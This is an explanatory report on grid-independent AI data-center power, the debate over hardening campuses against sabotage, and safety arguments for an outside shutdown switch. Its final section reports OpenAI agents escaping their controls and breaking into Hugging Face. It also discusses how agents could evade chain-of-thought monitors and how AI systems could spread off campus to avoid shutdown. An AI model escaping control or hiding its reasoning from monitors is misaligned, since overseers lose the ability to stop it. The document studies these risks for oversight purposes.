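# Grid-independent AI data centers: resilience against attack and the ability to shut down in an emergency

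## How AI campuses are powered and what happens when the grid connection fails

A grid-independent AI data center can run on its own power plants, without electricity from the public grid. Most data centers buy their power from a utility and keep batteries and diesel generators for emergencies. A growing number of developers plan sites that will generate much or all of their own electricity, mostly from natural gas. Many of these are AI campuses, which are sites with one or more data centers built mainly to train or run AI models. The largest campuses draw more than 1,000 megawatts (MW), at least as much as half a million American homes.

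National-security writers want continuity of compute, meaning AI data centers that keep working through attacks and failures such as sabotage or a blackout. Safety writers, by contrast, worry about loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. They want to preserve the option of an emergency shutdown, which means quickly stopping an AI system that is causing or threatening serious harm. Cutting the electricity seems the most obvious way for outsiders to do that. How much this would achieve depends on how power reaches the chips and what takes over when the grid supply fails.

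### From the grid to the chips

Power plants feed a network of high-voltage transmission lines. A large campus usually has its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and cables carry the power from there to the buildings. Operators often ask for two feeds from separate substations so that one failure does not cut off the site (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025, *MegaWatt Mayhem*, Idaho National Laboratory). Many operators aim for "five nines", or power 99.999% of the time, which allows just over five minutes of outage a year.

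Inside a building, the current passes through switchgear (heavy breakers that connect and protect circuits) and then through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which combines batteries with fast electronics. From the UPS it runs to the server racks, where power supplies convert alternating current to direct current. Small converters beside each chip then lower the voltage to about one volt.

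UPS designs differ in ways that matter later in the sequence. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that monitors the reliability of the US grid, describes the types in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A centralized UPS serves a block of 2 to 5 MW. A rack-level UPS serves 3 to 4 kilowatts (kW), so a 100 MW site using only these would need at least 25,000. A rotary UPS needs no battery bank because a spinning flywheel briefly carries the load while a clutch connects and starts a diesel engine.

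Cooling runs on a separate branch of the same supply. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and an AI rack may draw 50 to 100 kW, against 5 to 10 kW for a traditional one, according to a consultant interviewed in *Off-Grid Data Centers*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The batteries often do not cover the cooling. *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (Smolaks, 2026) lists among the proposed reforms an oversized UPS that would cover the whole data center "rather than just the IT equipment", which implies that many sites lack one. At those sites, the batteries keep the chips running, but the pumps and chillers depend on the generators starting promptly.

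AI training is also difficult to power because tens of thousands of chips work in step, so their demand rises and falls together. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues cite a 50 MW data center whose draw rose by 24 MW in about 0.3 seconds. Hundreds of power plants share such a jump on the public grid, but a campus that runs alone has to absorb it with its own equipment, usually with the help of large batteries.

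### Three ways to supply a campus

AI campuses most commonly use grid power with backup. The utility normally supplies all the electricity, and if that supply fails, batteries and generators power the site for minutes to days. The generators usually run on diesel and sit idle most of the year.

Other campuses combine a grid connection with on-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power, such as gas turbines, gas engines, fuel cells, solar panels with batteries, or one day nuclear reactors. Such a campus may be able to enter island mode, in which a breaker opens to disconnect it from the public grid and it runs on its on-site generation alone. Owning a power plant does not guarantee this ability. While a campus is connected, the grid holds the frequency at 60 hertz (Hz) and the campus plant follows it. Once the breaker opens, the plant has to hold frequency and voltage by itself, which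 requires suitable controls and enough capacity for the load. A campus has grid independence if it can run in island mode for as long as fuel and spare parts last.

A few campuses have no grid connection. Troutman also calls these sites "island-moded", although some of them have considered a limited grid link for emergencies. They still need backup power, and the consultant whom Troutman interviewed said that even natural gas plants need diesel generators behind them. Some of these sites later connect to the grid, as did Colossus 1, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in a few months with mobile gas turbines.

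Many off-grid AI data centers are planned, but few have been completed. As of July 2026, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, the research firm Cleanview counted 59 data centers that planned to build their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of MW). Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, tracked only 12 projects with on-site power as the main supply, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity. Earlier in the year, Latitude Media reported that few off-grid projects of a gigawatt or more, if any, had been completed. Developers usually choose on-site power for speed, because a grid connection can take years and they can start sooner with their own turbines. An executive at Skybox Datacenters, a Texas developer, told Troutman that the company prefers grid-connected campuses, but the volume of requests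 before the Texas grid operator delays them, so its newer projects will start behind the meter in the hope of connecting later. The chief executive of Joule, which is building an off-grid campus in Utah, said that customers want a grid connection as a "safety net", even if it comes five or more years later. Neither the Axios nor the Latitude account mentions protection against sabotage.

### From the first milliseconds to the last of the fuel

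Data centers more often face a brief voltage drop than a complete loss of grid power. A short circuit somewhere on the network lowers the voltage for a few hundredths of a second, and equipment inside the data center reacts as if an outage had begun. An electronic switch operates in a fraction of a cycle (one cycle of 60 Hz power lasts about 17 milliseconds), the UPS begins to feed the servers from its batteries, and a signal goes out to start the generators. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services giving his own views, describes this sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*.

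What happens next depends on the type of UPS and its settings. If the voltage returns to normal within milliseconds, a battery UPS usually transfers the load straight back to the grid. A rotary UPS starts its engine and stays on it, typically until a person transfers the load back by hand. Many sites also count voltage dips. According to *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026), the usual rule is that three dips below roughly 70 to 80% of normal voltage within 60 seconds lock the site onto backup power until someone resets it. The grid may have recovered well before then.

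If the grid stays down, the generators take over from the batteries. NERC notes that the batteries are meant only to cover short disturbances or the time a generator needs to start. Once the generators are running, cooling returns to full strength and the batteries recharge. How long the site can keep running then depends on its fuel and its generators. Without fuel deliveries, it eventually empties its tanks, runs for a few more minutes on its batteries, and stops. An operator who sees this coming can save the state of a training run and shut the servers down properly beforehand.

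Governments already count on data centers being able to keep working off the grid. During a grid emergency, a Texas law, Senate Bill 6, can require power users of 75 MW or more that have enough backup generation to run it or cut their demand, as Troutman explains. In October 2026 a federal emergency order let PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Kentucky, call on backup generation as a last resort, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

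### A 100 MW campus under each arrangement

A campus with a constant demand of 100 MW, cooling included, would need about 8 megawatt-hours (MWh) of battery energy to run for five minutes (100 MW × 5/60 of an hour), assuming for simplicity that the batteries cover the whole load. Running for two days would take 4,800 MWh (100 MW × 48 hours). That is nearly 600 times as much energy, which is why sites store the energy for long outages as fuel.

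Diesel holds roughly 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat per liter. If a large generator turns about 40% of that into electricity, it yields 4 kWh per liter. This is a round engineering assumption, and real generators vary with size and load. At that rate, generating 4,800 MWh takes 1.2 million liters of diesel, or about 317,000 US gallons, and the campus burns 25,000 liters an hour.

When a grid-supplied campus with backup power loses its grid connection, batteries carry it for up to five minutes while the generators start. If the generators don't start, the campus loses power when the batteries run out. If they do, the fuel in the tanks can run the chips for two days. Each further day takes 600,000 liters of fuel, or 20 road tankers of 30,000 liters each. If the tankers get through, the campus can keep running until generators begin to fail.

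If the same campus has a 100 MW gas plant that is already running and can enter island mode, a breaker disconnects the campus when the grid fails and the plant keeps supplying power. The batteries only smooth the transition, and no diesel is used. At the same 40% efficiency, the plant burns about 600,000 cubic meters of gas a day, which arrives by pipeline, so the campus can run for as long as the gas flows. If the gas stops, the campus still has two days of diesel. With only a 60 MW plant, the operator must either shut down 40 MW of computing or run diesel generators for the difference, in which case the 1.2 million liters would last five days. A plant that cannot hold its frequency without the grid will shut down when the grid fails, leaving the campus with only its backup power.

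A regional blackout does not directly affect the campus with no grid connection, but the campus must plan for the failure of its own plant. In July 2026, Axios reported, a fault knocked out the turbines of a small off-grid data center in Virginia for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel generators until they were restored. Supplying 100 MW for that long would take 2,400 MWh, or 600,000 liters of diesel, half of the store. A Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's building program with partners such as Oracle, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment.

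Spare machines are the main defense against generator failures. An investor whom Troutman interviewed put the reliability of a single power plant at around 90%, against the 99.999% that data centers want. A plant with 90% availability is out of action for 876 hours a year. Suppose a campus with 100 MW of demand uses 10 MW engines that are each available 90% of the time and fail independently. With ten engines, all ten must work to meet the load, which happens about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). To have at least ten working 99.999% of the time, the campus needs 19 engines, or 190 MW of capacity. Diesel backup reduces that number, but extra engines don't help if a single fault, such as a broken gas pipeline, stops them all. Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said in a public debate covered by Latitude Media that a site running as an island, without the grid,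 has to be overbuilt to reach the same reliability.

### The Northern Virginia events

The best evidence on how real sites behave comes from Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line. Automatic equipment then tried to re-energize the line three times from each end. The result was six faults in 82 seconds, according to NERC's review, and the line's protection worked as designed every time. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and pulled the local voltage down to 25 to 40% of normal.

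About 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers, left the grid. NERC learned from the owners that the data centers' own protection and controls had transferred the load to backup power; no utility equipment had disconnected it. About 1,260 MW left at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to counters that lock a site onto backup after several dips. Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and local voltage reached 7% above normal, so operators had to switch equipment out of service to bring the voltage down.

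NERC does not say how many data centers dropped off. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues put the number at 60, out of more than 200 in the area, and *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*, in Data Center Dynamics, gives the same figure in its headline. Blunt and Hiller (2026) reported about 70 in the Wall Street Journal article *A New Threat to Power Grids*.

On February 17, 2025, another high-voltage line malfunctioned and, according to Blunt and Hiller, roughly 40 data centers switched to backup power at the same time. PJM puts the lost load at about 1,500 MW. Utility Dive reported that NERC's annual reliability report lists a 1.8 GW loss that month, along with a separate drop of 428 MW. The American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's findings for 2025 counts two losses of more than 1,000 MW and many of more than 100 MW.

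The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account alongside preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. The line opened at 07:56:09, and automatic attempts to restore it caused further voltage dips. Dominion's timeline shows a loss of 2,970 MW of demand at 07:56:33. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers, another 1,099 MW, to disconnect at 07:57:40. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two losses. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM brought generation back into balance within nine minutes, and the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

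The cause was minor each time, and the amount of demand that disconnected has grown by a factor of 2.5 in two years. The Texas grid operator has estimated that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand would put its smaller system at risk of failure, according to Blunt and Hiller. Regulators are therefore pressing data centers to stay connected through brief dips. Texas adopted such rules in July 2026 for new sites above 75 MW, and PJM expects national requirements in 2027. NERC's draft definition of a computational load site covers only sites that connect to the main power system, so it would exclude a campus with no connection.

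The sites almost certainly kept computing through these events, but the evidence is indirect. NERC learned from the owners that the load had moved to backup systems, which are meant to keep the servers running. Savalia, who works in the industry, writes that in such a transfer the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction", but he is describing the general case. Talukdar and colleagues replayed the July 2024 dips on a test platform that combined real controllers with a simulated grid, and the UPS supplied the servers without interruption. However, they modelled an improved design sold by Verrus, where several of them work. Neither NERC's review nor Dominion's findings include server records, and grid measurements can't be used to distinguish a campus running on its own generators from one that has gone dark, because demand disappears from the grid in both cases. The disconnection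 on July 22 was also imperfect, as Dominion found that one data center had fed current back into the faulted line three times.

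## National-security arguments for and against campuses that survive an attack

The Northern Virginia data centers almost certainly kept computing when faulty lines disturbed their power supply. Advocates of continuity of compute want AI data centers to do the same during an attack on them or their utilities. Other strategists, who take the threat just as seriously, think rival powers restrain each other only while each can disable the other's AI projects, so a campus that nobody can disable might make war more likely.

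### The case for continuity of compute

In *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a US think tank, Courtney Manning and four co-authors begin the case for resilient data centers with the country's dependence on AI. Federal agencies list more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security. Over half of agencies are adopting AI agents, which decide and act without a human operator. Agents also manage work in emergency response, transport, telecommunications, banking and health care. These services are increasingly connected, so Manning and her co-authors expect a failure in one place to spread. An attack on a water or power utility could stop a data center, and other infrastructure that relies on its AI could then fail too.

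The figures are stronger evidence of wide adoption than of dependence. Manning and her co-authors write that more than 90% of federal workers use AI or plan to, but the title of the Google Cloud post they cite refers to agencies, not workers. An official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write letters during an outage. The high-impact uses are better evidence of dependence, although a count of them doesn't show how many have a manual fallback.

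Manning and her co-authors mainly propose redundancy. In a 2N design, the operator duplicates the whole system, so a 100 MW campus would need a second full set of chips, cooling and power equipment. Against the most extreme threats, they recommend spare capacity elsewhere in the region or hundreds of miles away. However, they estimate that only 1% of data center capacity is available, and they report that about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026. Electricity is the main constraint. In December 2025, PJM failed for the first time to secure enough supply for 2027 and 2028, falling about 6.6 GW short of the reserve it needs. They therefore treat faster permits for power plants as a security measure.

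They estimate that closing the gaps by 2030 would take at least $500 billion for "AI compute generation" and $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses, on top of current projections. They show no calculation for either number, but cite an article on computing demand by the consultancy Bain for the first and a commercial guide to data center construction costs for the second. Neither total is very reliable, but the 250-to-1 ratio shows that they expect security to come mostly from extra capacity, with only a small share of the spending going to defenses.

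One proposal would make AI data centers the 17th sector of US critical infrastructure. A presidential memorandum of April 2024, NSM-22, lists 16 sectors and assigns each to a federal agency that can set minimum security requirements. Data centers have no sector of their own, so no agency takes the lead when somebody attacks one. Under the proposal, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would set security baselines for the largest sites, and their operators would have to report incidents. President Trump could make the change by amending the memorandum.

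None of these proposals requires a campus to run without the grid. New power plants anywhere on the network would help supply the extra data centers, and a spare site in another region would cover for one that lost its electricity. The argument for grid independence also assumes that an attacker could keep the grid down for longer than a campus's backup power lasts. How plausible that is depends on what attackers have already done or prepared to do.

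### Attacks and intrusions so far

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit Gulf data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to AWS's account in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage. The American Security Project counts all three as struck, which slightly overstates what AWS reported.

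AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that one accident should not disable two zones. Iranian drone strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE region offline, and computing, storage and database services failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run cloud services on the largest scale. Iranian state media said the purpose was to find out whether the United States hosted military and intelligence work at the sites.

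The attack supports two of the claims Manning and her co-authors make: governments at war now treat data centers as targets, and an outage at a few buildings can spread to banks and their customers. It is much weaker evidence for grid independence. The strikes damaged structures and disrupted power delivery to AWS's equipment, and a private power plant can't run servers in a wrecked building. Spare capacity beyond the attacker's reach would have helped more. The services that failed were general cloud services, so the attack isn't direct evidence about campuses that train AI models.

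Hacking by Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government, is better evidence that an attacker might target the electricity supply. In February 2024, CISA reported with high confidence that China had kept access to US communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt critical functions in a conflict over Taiwan. According to the American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations, including 13 gas pipeline operators and the port of Houston. The hackers spent ten months inside a small municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which supplies electricity and water.

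CISA described access that China was holding in reserve, and nobody can know in advance how much damage it would do. The possibility still matters for AI campuses because an attack on many utilities at once would come during a war or just before one, when the government would most want its AI systems and the fuel trucks and repair crews that a campus relies on would be busy elsewhere. Most data centers aim for at least 12 hours of backup power and water, according to Simonovich and Beato's *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*. That is enough for an ordinary blackout but not for weeks of repairs. A campus with its own power plant could keep running during those weeks if its fuel kept coming.

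Harry Krejsa, of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, linked the campaign to AI in Real Clear Energy's *AI Power Demand Is Remaking Our Energy Ecosystem* (2025). They argued that competition over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, is probably making China more eager to hold the US grid at risk. In support, they cited a strategy paper co-written by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They proposed a grid that can isolate a disturbance and recover by itself, supplied by many dispersed sources, including data centers with behind-the-meter nuclear plants. They want on-site plants to strengthen the public grid, so their argument supports a campus that can enter island mode but otherwise stays connected.

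On-site generation also has weaknesses an attacker could exploit. A campus that burns gas depends on a pipeline, and pipeline operators were among Volt Typhoon's victims. Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at the power-plant maker Siemens Energy, and Beato, of the World Economic Forum, write that on-site plants can run a facility at full capacity "indefinitely", though fuel and spare parts set a limit. They also warn that part of any data center must connect to outside networks, so its operator has to protect and monitor the power plant's digital controls as carefully as the servers. A developer that builds its own plant takes on security work that a utility would otherwise do.

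Many of the threats the American Security Project lists are domestic. In one industry survey, 61% of respondents named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024. Opponents of AI have attacked generators and other outdoor equipment with homemade explosives, and industry surveys suggest that insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. Data centers also depend on municipal water systems. In November 2023, Iranian hackers forced the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to run equipment by hand. Operators rarely report intrusions because no rule requires them to, so there is no reliable count. Grid independence would do little to protect a data center from an insider or a failed water supply.

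A campus with no grid connection would remove one danger to other people, because it could not cause a disturbance on the grid. Manning and her co-authors warn that attackers who gained control of a large data center could make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW and set off failures across the grid. The Virginia events suggest how large a disturbance could become if demand at many sites rose or fell at the same time.

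### US policy on power for strategic AI sites

According to the American Security Project, the Trump administration declared building data centers a national-security imperative in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and told federal agencies and infrastructure providers to adopt AI in their daily work. It also directed officials to develop standards for high-security data centers that military and intelligence agencies would use. Those standards did not yet exist in June 2026.

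Two executive orders from 2025 deal with power more directly. Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed the same month as the plan, speeds up federal permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load, and for power equipment that mainly serves them, including gas turbines and nuclear equipment. Executive Order 14299, from May 2025, covers advanced reactors for national security. It requires the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, and allows the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centers at its own sites as critical defense facilities.

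These measures make it easier to build a power plant beside an AI campus, and the reactor order gives a security reason for doing so. But a plant beside the campus doesn't by itself make the campus independent of the grid, because a company that uses the faster permits to get electricity sooner may never buy the controls and spare machines it would need to run without the grid.

Later steps have mostly concerned grid connections and cybersecurity. In April 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced that it intended to act on how large loads connect to the interstate transmission system. But states still control local distribution, and Manning and her co-authors expect earlier federal reforms to do little to ease connection queues over the next one to three years. In the defense authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress asked the Defense Department to study by December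 2026 how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and their supporting infrastructure. A House bill, H.R. 5927, would let the government use the Defense Production Act, its main law for steering industry in emergencies, for designated AI infrastructure.

A 2015 law that protected companies from liability when they told the government about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until September 30, 2026. Federal policy gives private campuses help with building but few obligations to withstand an attack. Federal agencies can require redundancy in the cloud services they buy, but most critical infrastructure is privately owned, and its owners don't have to meet the same rules.

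### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which Krejsa and Montgomery cited in favor of a stronger grid, contains the best-known argument against fortifying AI projects. It describes a form of deterrence that it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

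The argument starts with what a state would fear if a rival came close to superintelligence. A rival that kept control of the system could use it to develop weapons that would overwhelm everyone else. If the rival lost control, the system could endanger every country. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so its leaders would rather sabotage the project than wait. They could do this in ways ranging from covertly spoiling a training run to physically damaging the data center. Every government can foresee this, so none would dare to race for a monopoly on superintelligence.

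Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible. Developing the most advanced AI models requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They think the case for sabotage is clearest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research without humans and each generation builds the next.

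The deterrent works only while the projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the situation with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. A country with a very good missile shield could strike first and expect to survive the reply, so even a defensive shield was dangerous. The three authors suggest that governments reach a similar understanding not to fortify data centers. They also recommend transparency about what data centers are doing, sites far from population centers, and a clear escalation ladder, which is a sequence of increasingly severe responses that each side knows in advance.

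Hendrycks and Khoja state the advice on hardening more narrowly, saying that states should avoid protecting AI development against sabotage "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". Protection is also expensive and would leave a state less to spend on research. If the state carried on despite warnings and minor sabotage, other governments would take this as proof of hostile intent and could justify stronger action.

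### From data centers to their power supply

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes power plants on its escalation ladder, but applying its theory to grid independence is an inference. A government that wanted to interrupt a training run on a rival's territory might be able to do so at a grid-supplied campus by disrupting the utility, without attacking the campus. If the campus were grid-independent, the government would have to tolerate the project or attack the site and its power plant. By this reasoning, on-site power removes one of the milder options. Sabotage would be harder to carry out, which would make the threat less believable, and it would be more dangerous if it happened.

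The effect may be small, because backup power already weakens that option. The 100 MW campus in the earlier example could run for two days on stored diesel alone. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts sabotage as successful only if it delays US AI development by at least six months. A blackout lasting days would fall far short of that unless it also damaged equipment. It would serve mainly as a warning, though warnings matter on an escalation ladder because they give both sides time to negotiate.

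On-site generation can also fit the theory well. Sabotaging a public utility cuts off homes and hospitals along with the campus, while sabotaging a plant that serves only the campus cuts off nobody else. Delaney writes that supporters of mutual sabotage should want data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. A remote campus with an unprotected gas plant fits that description better than one powered by a city's grid.

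The theory treats protection against attack as the problem, whoever owns the power plant. A reactor in a bunker would look like preparation for an attack, while a row of gas turbines that a developer bought to avoid a five-year wait for a grid connection probably would not. Cases in between are harder to judge because equipment installed for ordinary reliability also helps in an attack. The nine spare engines in the earlier example would let the campus keep running after losing several to sabotage. A rival government can't see the developer's motives, and Hendrycks and Khoja's advice depends on how the hardening looks from outside.

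These arguments all concern sabotage by foreign governments. A campus able to withstand such sabotage could in principle still be shut down by its own government.

### Objections and replies

Early criticism came from RAND, a US policy research organization. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that threats to attack a rival's AI facilities were credible. Mazarr has since restated their reasoning. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistake could start the war the threats were meant to prevent.

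This dispute is partly about what counts as a target. RAND's argument concerns the whole AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja's concerns the few sites that can train the most advanced models. If those sites remain few, a government might stop them with a handful of attacks. If companies spread the work across many campuses, or learn to train one model across several, the RAND objection becomes stronger, whether or not any of the campuses has its own power plant.

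AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two dangers of poor visibility. A government might miss the signs that a rival is about to achieve dominance, or it might mistake normal activity for a threat and carry out needless sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they attribute the risk to the race itself, since states would have the same fears without any theory of deterrence. They want inspections and regular talks to reduce that risk. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit.

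In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, visible attacks and weapons that survive a first strike. They think AI development clearly fails to meet four of them and may not meet the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test because their theory does not rely on retaliation. Under this theory, a state disables a rival's project before it succeeds, so the state does not need forces that survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can identify the saboteur.

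That reply deals with some of the seven conditions better than others. Sabotage doesn't need a surviving retaliatory force, but it does need a reasonable chance of success. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that too, because a state could rebuild its data centers, move a training run to another site or put its hardware underground. They suggest that the United States could instead harden AI development, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules. An unnamed commenter who defends the theory replied beneath their essay that states should work to preserve mutual vulnerability as technology changes, for instance by keeping their computing centralized and unfortified. The commenter conceded that hardening and dispersal would be attractive to a state that wanted to escape the arrangement.

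Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that hardening would make the world safer. In his reading, the Cold War stayed peaceful because both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. He proposes that the United States promise not to attack other countries' AI projects while it disperses, conceals, defends and hardens its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND make a similar argument in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the US AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict and avoid disruption to its technological progress, and they don't present this as a way to win the race.

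Both sides draw on the history of nuclear strategy, but they disagree about which part of it an AI campus resembles. Mazarr compares AI infrastructure to a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, whose survival discourages a first strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a campus that pursues superintelligence to a missile shield, because its success would free its owner from the fear of retaliation. Which comparison fits depends on how quickly AI could produce a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, which would give rivals time to adapt. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. If they are right, a campus that could not be stopped during those months would be very dangerous, even if its resilience had been useful before.

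The arguments also depend on what kind of work a campus does. Manning and her co-authors worry about services that agencies and infrastructure operators already use, while the theory of mutual sabotage concerns projects to build much more powerful systems. A government could protect existing services without making those projects harder to stop, for example by keeping spare capacity for essential services at smaller sites with secure power. The two aims conflict when a single campus runs those services and trains the next generation of models.

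Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees about a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to cause a six-month delay, and then about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives roughly 25% for the whole sequence. The figures are personal judgments, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China's willingness to act would depend on how it expected the United States to respond.

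Delaney's advice on hardening depends on whether a person prefers mutual sabotage or a US race. He advises those who prefer sabotage to leave AI projects open enough for cyberattacks to work, because rivals would then have less reason to use missiles. He advises those who prefer a race to harden data centers in advance and invest in training that runs across many sites. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause, and how much a person minds sharing the future with China. Delaney recommends research on verification under either view, since it would help governments enforce any agreement to pause or constrain AI development.

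## Safety arguments for keeping AI compute easy to switch off

The strategists who favor mutual sabotage want rival governments to be able to stop one another's AI projects. Safety writers worry more broadly that a company might lose control of its AI system or refuse to switch it off, and they want someone outside the company to have a lawful way to stop it. Cutting off electricity appeals to them because every AI chip needs it and utilities already know how to disconnect a customer.

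### The case for an outside switch

The case rests on four claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

1. A developer's software controls and the developer itself may fail together.
2. A large AI campus needs a physical supply of electricity, and its owner can neither move the campus nor hide it.
3. A utility, or another third party that controls the supply, fails for different reasons than the developer does.
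4. A campus with its own power plant no longer depends on that third party.

If all four hold, grid independence removes a safeguard that the developer cannot replace from inside.

The value of an outside switch depends heavily on whether it fails for different reasons than the developer's own controls. If those controls fail in 1 of every 100 emergencies, an outside switch that fails half the time for unrelated reasons cuts the share of emergencies that nobody stops to 1 in 200. A switch that fails only 1 time in 20 doesn't reduce that share at all if it fails in every emergency where the developer's controls have also failed.

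The emergency shutdown systems at the leading AI companies are software that the developers run themselves. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads each agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

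Such a system can fail in several ways at once. The monitor will miss an agent whose written reasoning doesn't reveal what it is doing, and the company that employs the responders loses money whenever they pause its work. However, OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this is the company's own estimate about an incident it had already studied. If the estimate is right, a working internal alarm would be faster than any outside switch, and the switch would matter only if the alarm didn't go off or the company ignored it.

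There is good evidence that large AI data centers are hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. At 700 watts each, those chips draw 7 MW before cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings, substations, power lines and waste heat, and burying a power line takes long enough for them to detect the digging. Data centers with fewer than about 100 chips are difficult to find. A campus with its own power plant might have no transmission line, but turbines and a gas pipeline are also hard to conceal.

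A power cut can stop a data center campus for certain, but it stops an AI system only while the system still depends on that campus, and the software may move elsewhere. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if an AI system is confined to data centers, but they don't know whether it is feasible at all once a system has spread across personal computers.

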